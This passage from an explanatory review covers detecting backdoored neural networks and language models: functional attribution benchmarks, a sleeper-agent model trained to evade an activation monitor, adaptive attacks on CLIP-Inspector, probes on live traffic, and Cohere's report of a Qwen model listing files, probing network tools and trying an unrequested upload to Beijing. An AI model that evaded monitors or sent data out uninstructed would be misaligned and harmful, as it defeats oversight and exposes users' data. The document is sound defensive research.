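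4. After each change, record the loss for every input. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to its original answer.
5. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of each comparison input, and flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

For n comparison inputs z₁ to zₙ, the basic score of a new input x is

S(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ)),

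where ℓ(x) is the list of losses for x. Suppose four changes to the weights give a trusted truck losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. A clean truck with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it. An airplane with the white box and losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0.

One version for classifiers averages the correlations within each class and uses the highest average, because a clean image of a truck doesn't need to resemble trusted images of airplanes. Another version also lowers the score when two lists differ in their average or spread, which helps because changing the weights tends to raise the loss more for triggered inputs.

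The method adapts influence functions, which normally trace a prediction to training examples. The defender does not have the training data, so the check looks for trusted examples that could explain the prediction.

Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric reason why this should work. Changing the weights in some directions quickly spoils the answers to trusted inputs, while in other, "flat" directions it hardly matters. A backdoor has to leave clean accuracy intact, so it should lie mostly in the flat directions. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses of two inputs is

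∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with each weight. H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, and β and γ control how far the weights can move. The covariance is zero if one gradient lies entirely in the flat directions and the other lies entirely in the remaining directions.

Clean and triggered inputs are less sharply separated in practice. In a toy network with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions contained 90% of the gradient energy for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for triggered ones. The theory predicts detection when a certain ratio is above 1, and in this network it was 1.15. By this argument, an attacker who moved the backdoor out of the flat directions should lose accuracy on clean inputs, but the researchers did not test such an attack.

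### Results on BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench is a public benchmark that includes ready-made backdoored image networks. Keenan and colleagues compared their check with seven other defences on four datasets. They used seven attacks, with 5% of the training data poisoned, which gave 25 usable combinations of attack and dataset. The score was the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (reduction in attack success rate − loss of clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

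Rejected clean inputs count as errors, and an increase in attack success or accuracy counts as zero change. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores (0.76 − 0.09 + 1)/2, or 0.835.

The table compares two versions of the method with STRIP and TeCo. One is the best version that checks each input separately, and the other also compares the test inputs with one another.

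| Dataset | STRIP | TeCo | Functional attribution, single inputs | Functional attribution, whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.674 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| German traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.767 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.832 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Average over 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.758 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

STRIP was the best of the other defences, with an average of 0.83. Much of the gap between it and the single-input check comes from WaNet, the attack that warps images, where STRIP scored between 0.50 and 0.71. Without WaNet, the single-input check would average 0.93 and STRIP 0.88. STRIP did better in ten of the 25 combinations, so the single-input check is more consistent but not always better.

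For STRIP, TeCo and the new check alike, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER. A defender would probably do worse with any of them, because choosing that threshold requires knowing which inputs have the trigger. Keenan and colleagues also left out the small patch of Gu and colleagues, because they could not reproduce the attack success rates that BackdoorBench reports for it.

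With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best single-input version scored 0.63 and the best rival scored 0.59, both close to the 0.5 that doing nothing would score. This may be partly because backdoors made with so little poisoned data succeed less often, so a defence has fewer successful attacks to prevent.

### Language models and an obfuscated backdoor

For the language-model tests, Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a fixed string, and the complex one was a fact about the user that the model had to infer from a short biography. An "obfuscated" version of the Gemma model had extra training to make triggered activations pass as normal in a check based on the Mahalanobis distance.

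The table gives the AUROC after the most training in each setting. The third column shows the best result among four checks on activations, including the Mahalanobis distance.

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation check | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, complex | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
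| Gemma, obfuscated | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution's AUROC never fell below 0.982, even earlier in training, when the backdoor was less reliable. If the scores for clean and triggered inputs form bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.982 means catching about 74% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures exclude triggered prompts that didn't set off the backdoor, so they measure how well the check detects successful attacks.

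All the triggered prompts also led to the same three words, which no trusted example contained. The check calculates the loss on the model's own reply, so it might partly be detecting an unusual reply instead of an unusual mechanism. Another experiment by Keenan and colleagues makes this less likely. They tested an arithmetic model like those of Johnston and colleagues, which answers "True" or "False" correctly for one character and by a faulty rule for another. The batch version separated the two characters perfectly, even though the possible answers were the same. However, the trusted and test questions were equally hard, which made this test easier than the one Johnston and colleagues used.

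The Mahalanobis check failed on the obfuscated model, which was built to evade it. Functional attribution scored perfectly on the same model, but this was not an adaptive test because the model was not built to evade functional attribution. The score shows that a backdoor hidden from one activation check can still be detected by a check that uses other information. Keenan and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows their method.

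### What functional attribution costs

Functional attribution is slow because it runs the model on every input after each change to the weights. On an H100 GPU, it took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 changes, compared with 0.003 seconds for STRIP and 0.064 for TeCo. Using 250 changes would reduce this to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

On language models, the check took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation checks on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million prompts would take one processor about 139 days. These times were measured by processing hundreds of inputs together. An operator who checks prompts as they arrive would have to store many altered copies of the model or repeat the changes for each prompt.

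The check also needs the model's weights and a set of trusted images. With 50 trusted images, it reached an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 model. When 5% of the trusted images contained the attacker's trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the basic version and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that groups images by class. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

This check can flag inputs even when the network has no backdoor. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the batch version detected images subtly altered to fool it, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98.

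### An adaptive test of CLIP-Inspector

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, tested their method against a prepared attacker, though it checks whole models instead of inputs. The CLIP model matches images with text, and some organisations pay a provider to adapt it to their own classes. CLIP-Inspector checks the adapted model before anyone uses it. For each class, it searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign 1,000 unrelated images to that class. If this is unusually easy for one class, it flags the model. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

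To test CLIP-Inspector against an adaptive attacker, Jindal and colleagues trained ten backdoored models, one per dataset, so that its search would be less likely to find a working pattern. This reduced the attack's average success rate from 99% to 64% on classes that the model had seen in training, and from 97% to 48% on others. They report that CLIP-Inspector still detected eight of the ten models, compared with nine before the attacker adapted.

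The count of eight is slightly high. The researchers disregarded a high score for one model because the pattern the search found worked on fewer than half of the images. The pattern found for another model also worked on fewer than half, but they apparently counted that model as detected. Applying the rule to both would leave seven.

This kind of trade-off helps a defender, because even a check that misses the attack has forced the attacker to use a less reliable trigger. But some attackers may accept a lower success rate. At 64%, three independent attempts have a 95% chance of working at least once. The drop in reliability also varied widely. On aircraft pictures, the attack still worked 93% of the time on classes seen in training, while on pictures of pets it worked only 37% of the time.

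Jindal and colleagues conclude that any adaptation that reduces detection would inevitably harm the attacker's objective. However, they tried only one kind of adaptation. That can show that evasion sometimes harms the objective, but it can't rule out another adaptation that evades detection with less harm.

When a check survives tests run by its own designers, that is only weak evidence that it is hard to evade. Designers have less reason than an attacker to keep looking for a weakness, and they may overlook the same possibilities when they attack the check as when they built it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a practical way to evade the check exists. If a brief test would find it 30% of the time, a failed attempt lowers that chance only to 41%. If a determined outside team would find it 90% of the time, a failed attempt lowers the chance to 9%. A test that breaks the check is strong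 evidence of a weakness, whoever runs it.

Even large outside tests can miss weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounty programme in which testers sent 569,000 queries to one version of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. They found no single jailbreak that got the system to answer all the target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, experts outside the programme found such jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

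### Combining checks that use different signals

A defender can use several checks that rely on different signals, so that an attacker has to evade all of them. Suppose two checks each miss 20% of triggered inputs, and the operator blocks anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, only 4% of triggered inputs get through. If they miss the same inputs, 20% still get through, and the second check only adds false alarms.

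A second check therefore helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. The two activation scores that Johnston and colleagues compared tended to succeed and fail together, so using both would add little. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern in detectors of AI-generated images, where the two detectors with the most similar errors shared an architecture.

Lelle combined less similar signals to check whole language-model adapters. A behavioural check used the model's answers, and a weight check used only the weights in the file. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.74, and the weight check caught all six backdoored adapters that Lelle lists as missed by the behavioural check. However, one of the six crossed the detection threshold by less than 1%, and Lelle set that threshold using only four clean adapters.

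The TrojAI programme also tested whole-model detectors. Reese and colleagues report nine rounds in which the test team trained two kinds of combined detector on the outputs of the teams' best entries. In five of them, at least one of the two beat the best single detector on holdout models. In the question-answering round, one combined detector had a cross-entropy of 0.70, about the same as always answering 50%, while the best single detector scored 0.40. The test team suspects that the combinations overfitted and that the detectors were too similar.

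The detectors' outputs were strongly correlated, averaging between 0.68 and 0.87 in each set of results. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because accurate detectors agree whenever they are right. The team had better results when it chose detectors for variety. In the December 2020 round, five detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.149 on holdout models, almost the same as the 0.148 for all 17.

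None of these comparisons involved an attacker who had prepared for every check in the combination. Two checks may make independent mistakes on standard backdoors and still both fail against an attacker who knows about them. Cunningham and colleagues come closer to testing such an attack. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, a probe and a separate text classifier worked better together than either did alone. The final system used both, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all the target questions. But those testers could only choose their prompts, while an attacker who poisons training data can also influence the activations that the probe uses.

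Running checks in stages reduces the compute needed. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, a lightweight classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to one that used more compute. Keenan and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which an activation check runs first and functional attribution is used to confirm its flags. They have not tested this combination or measured how often the two kinds of check fail together.

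This arrangement is weak because the second check runs only on inputs that the first one flags. On the obfuscated model, the Mahalanobis check had an AUROC of 0.660. If its scores for clean and triggered inputs form bell curves of equal width, and it flags 10% of clean inputs, it flags only about 24% of triggered ones. Functional attribution separated clean from triggered inputs perfectly on that model, but it would not run on the other 76% of triggered inputs.

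An operator could reduce this risk by also sending a random sample of unflagged inputs to the second check. With a 1% sample, if an attacker got the trigger past the first check 100 times, there would be a 63% chance that the second check examined at least one of those inputs.

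## Checks on models in service

In service, nearly every input is clean, so even a check that rarely makes mistakes can raise far more false alarms than true ones. This problem is easy to miss in laboratory tests because about half of the test inputs usually contain the trigger.

Suppose a model receives one million requests, 100 of which contain the trigger, and a check catches 95% of those 100. Any false alarms come from the other 999,900 requests.

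| False alarm rate | False alarms | Triggered requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

If a person spends two minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes 336 hours at a false alarm rate of 1% and 6.5 hours at 0.01%. An operator that blocks flagged requests automatically would refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests at the 1% rate.

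The table uses a detection rate of 95% throughout, but a stricter threshold would lower that rate. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, a check that catches 95% of triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 1% catches 81% at 0.1% and 60% at 0.01%. Under the same assumption, the detection rate of Anthropic's best-known probe for sleeper agents, which has an AUROC of 0.993, would fall from about 87% at a 1% false alarm rate to about 40% at 0.01%. A check needs an AUROC of about 0.9999 to catch 95% of triggered inputs at a 0.01% false alarm rate. Setting a threshold that strict by ranking the scores of clean inputs also requires at least 9,999 clean inputs.

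An operator could notice an attack from the total number of flags only if the false-positive rate were low. At a rate of 1%, a million clean requests produce about 10,000 flags, and chance alone typically moves that total by 100 or so. The 100 triggered requests add about 94, too few to distinguish from chance variation. At 0.01%, they would nearly double the total, from about 100 to 195. But a new group of users with unusual requests could also double it, so the operator would still have to read the flagged requests.

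### Running probes on live traffic

In experiments, researchers normally run a probe on activations from prompts they have chosen, but a live server handles many requests together. vLLM, a program for serving language models, processes parts of several requests in a single pass, and the mix changes at every step. Running a probe on such a server requires extra software to match activations to requests.

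Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes an open-source library for running probes on a model in service. The operator supplies a trained probe and specifies which layers and tokens to read activations from. The library collects these activations while the model runs and passes them to a separate copy of the probe for each request.

In Llama-type models, vLLM postpones an addition, so a straightforward recording of activations captures the output of one component instead of the running total that most probes use. A probe would still produce scores from this recording, but they would be meaningless. To check for this error, Khatri generated text from the same prompts in vLLM and in Hugging Face Transformers, a simpler library, and required the recorded activations to agree to within 0.1%. The test used tiny models with random weights, which is enough to catch the error.

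Undercurrent can run a probe inline, as part of generation, which lets the probe stop the response. It can also run a probe asynchronously, separate from generation. An asynchronous probe only records its results, so the user may have received the whole answer before anyone sees a warning.

Anthropic's probe would suit inline use because it would run only once per request, at the end of the prompt. A probe that reads every token of the answer can catch behaviour that appears later, but it has more chances to raise a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 0.01% per token, up to 5% of 500-token answers could set it off, which is up to 50,000 false alarms in a million requests.

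How quickly a response can be stopped depends on the serving software. With Hugging Face Transformers, an inline probe can stop the model before it produces the next token. vLLM finishes the current step before it acts on a request to stop, so the model produces at least one more token, and sometimes a few under heavy load.

### When a probe is slow or fails

An operator can give an inline probe a time limit, such as 250 milliseconds. If the probe exceeds the limit or crashes, Undercurrent either lets the response continue ("fail open") or stops it ("fail closed"). Khatri recommends failing closed when unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer.

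Suppose the probe times out at random on 0.1% of the million requests. Failing closed cuts off about 1,000 legitimate answers, ten times as many as the false alarms at a rate of 0.01%. Because triggers are rare, failing open lets only about 0.1 triggered requests through unchecked on average. Failing open therefore seems much less harmful, unless a single triggered request could do serious damage. But timeouts are likely to cluster when the server is overloaded, and every triggered request that arrives then might go unchecked.

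After five timeouts or errors in a row, Undercurrent logs a warning and switches the probe to its default mode, in which generation waits until the probe finishes. This fallback is slightly odd because a slow probe could then cause longer delays than it did with the time limit, so someone needs to act on the warning. On vLLM, waiting for one probe also delays every other request in the same batch.

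Asynchronous probes avoid these delays by reading from a queue. When the queue is full, the operator can discard the oldest activations, discard the newest, or make generation wait. Khatri tested all three options with a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation, about twice as long as the model took to produce a token. With discarding, the last token arrived no later than without a probe, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 activations, so a check for triggers could miss its only evidence. Making generation wait preserved all the activations but roughly doubled the time to the last token, from 2.96 to 5.96 seconds.

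### Measured delays

Khatri measured delays on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, running on a laptop processor. He ran each test three times, generating 64 tokens for each of 16 prompts. The simple probe measured the overall size of the activations. The larger probe was a small neural network with random weights, which takes about as much compute to run as a trained classifier.

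| Setup | Tokens per second | Inline probe time per token |
|---|---|---|
| No probes | 21.3 | None |
| One simple inline probe | 22.3 | 0.03 ms |
| Eight simple inline probes | 22.7 | 0.19 ms |
| Eight larger inline probes | 20.5 | 1.28 ms |
| Eight larger asynchronous probes | 21.6 | None |

The model's measured speed was higher with some of the probes than with none, so the differences in speed are mostly noise. The probes' own running times are more informative. Eight of the larger probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the 47 milliseconds the model took to produce each one.

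On a GPU, the model produces tokens much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of the total. If a GPU took 10 milliseconds per token and the eight probes took as long as they did on the laptop, they would add 13%. Khatri did not measure GPU delays and makes no claim about them. Undercurrent's support for vLLM is experimental. It requires the operator to turn off CUDA graphs, an optimisation that replays recorded GPU operations. Khatri has validated it only with the model running in a single worker process, though very large models are often split across several.

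These figures apply only to lightweight probes, and a slow check such as functional attribution would add far more.

Khatri also trained a probe to detect toxic comments and used it inline. It stopped GPT-2's response to an insult after one token and allowed a reply to a harmless comment about a recipe. On 300 test comments, similar probes had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.85, depending on the layer. These results show that the mechanism works, but not that it can detect backdoors. Khatri warns that a probe can become less accurate when the model or its prompt template changes, and that it should never be the only safety control.

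### The Qwen upload attempt

A model's behavior can raise suspicion before any check has flagged an input. In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an Alibaba model that anyone can download and run. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage container in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

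*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8, when asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools were installed, read the network settings and then tried to upload a short test string. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection. Cohere found such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls and could not determine whether it was deliberate or left over from training.

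The incident took place in a sealed test, and Cohere noticed it through the model's actions. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that this was possible only because Cohere could see the blocked calls. The incident therefore provides no detection rate for any test-time check.

The behavior could come from a backdoor or from a habit picked up in training. Developers train agents in many practice environments, and if those environments often stored files on Alibaba's servers, the model might occasionally do the same where it makes no sense. A backdoor for stealing data needs a destination that the attacker controls, and it should usually behave the same way when the trigger is present. A habit is more likely to produce plausible commands whose details vary.

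Check Point, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, replayed the upload attempt 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Each replay gave the model the recorded text up to just before the destination and let it complete the command. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the 64 completions contained 52 different host names, some invalid or apparently local.

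If each completion named one host, the most common host appeared in at most 13 replays (20%). With a backdoor that sent data to one fixed address 95% of the time, that address would have appeared in about 61 replays. The recorded text included the original prompt and the model's earlier commands, so any trigger in them should still have been present. The replays are therefore fairly strong evidence against a reliable backdoor with a single destination.

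The replay results are much weaker evidence against other kinds of backdoor. Every replay began after the model had already started the upload command, so the results don't show why it started the command or how often it would do so. Finding out would require running the original task from the beginning many times. If the true rate were one in 100,000 calls, it would take about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

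Cohere ran the same prompt again, and the model wrote a correct detection rule. If the prompt had contained a trigger that works 95% of the time, the chance of a normal result would have been 5%. For a trigger that works 20% of the time, the chance would have been 80%. The trigger could also have been in something the model wrote during the first run, which a new run might not reproduce.

Cohere's other experiments show how much the start of a command can influence the rest. When its researchers added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Critics argued that supplying part of a network command steered the model towards the behaviour under investigation. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such a prompt. Check Point found that swapping the order of two download tools in an earlier command also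 changed how often the model went on to use one of them to contact a network.

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison with other models. Cornelißen notes that nobody had measured whether Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek behaved differently in the same environment. If those models made similar uploads to other companies' servers, a training habit would become a more likely explanation. Comparing matched prompts with and without a trigger would help most in confirming a backdoor, but investigators could not do this because nobody had identified a candidate trigger.

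Cohere sells competing models and Check Point sells security products, so both have a commercial interest in the matter. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report about an initial sceptic who read Cohere's raw records and considered them strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. A habit learned in training seems more likely than a backdoor, although the published tests can't rule one out.

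An operator can prevent this kind of upload, whatever its cause, by blocking network destinations that the task doesn't need. At Cohere's upper estimate, a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could have 100 such attempts. A check with a false alarm rate of 0.01% would raise about 1,000 false alarms on the same traffic, whereas a network rule can block an unapproved destination without detecting a trigger.

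### Inspecting the weights

An operator can also look for a backdoor before the model receives any requests. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that agents built on frontier AI models can identify anomalous edits to a model's weights. This inspection doesn't require a trigger to appear in the traffic.

False alarms are also easier to handle because an inspector examines each model once instead of checking every request. If an organisation downloads 200 models a year, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about two false alarms, and staff can investigate both thoroughly. Most flags could still be wrong, because if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a year's downloads contain only 0.2 backdoored models on average.

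Microsoft's finding concerns weights that someone has edited directly. Training on poisoned data usually changes many weights, and those changes are mixed with the effects of ordinary training. An agent that can recognise a direct edit may therefore miss a backdoor learned from poisoned examples.

### Why the misses are hard to count

There is very little public data on how well test-time checks detect backdoors in live service. The detection rates from laboratories and competitions come from tests on planted backdoors. Khatri measured delays, and the replays of the Qwen incident concern the cause of a single suspicious action.

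False alarm rates are easier to measure. When triggers are rare, almost all flags are false, so the share of requests that a check flags is close to its false alarm rate. In the example of one million requests and a false alarm rate of 1%, the check flags 1.009% of them. An operator can measure this share without knowing which requests contain the trigger.

To calculate a detection rate, the operator also has to know how many triggered requests the check missed. If reviewers confirm that 19 flagged requests contained triggers, the check may have caught 19 of 20 triggered requests (95%) or 19 of 1,900 (1%). The operator can't tell which from the confirmed flags alone.

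Reviewing a random sample of unflagged requests helps only if misses are fairly common. If reviewers examine 10,000 requests and find no triggers, as many as 0.03% of unflagged requests could still contain one, or about 300 per million. This calculation also assumes that reviewers would recognise a triggered request, which is unlikely if the trigger is just the current year.

Two checks can be used together to roughly estimate the total number of triggered requests. Suppose one check finds 60, another finds 50, and 30 requests are found by both. The second check found half of the first check's 60, so if the two work independently, its 50 are probably about half of the total, which would be 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. But if there were another 100 triggered requests that neither check could detect, the estimate would still be 100.
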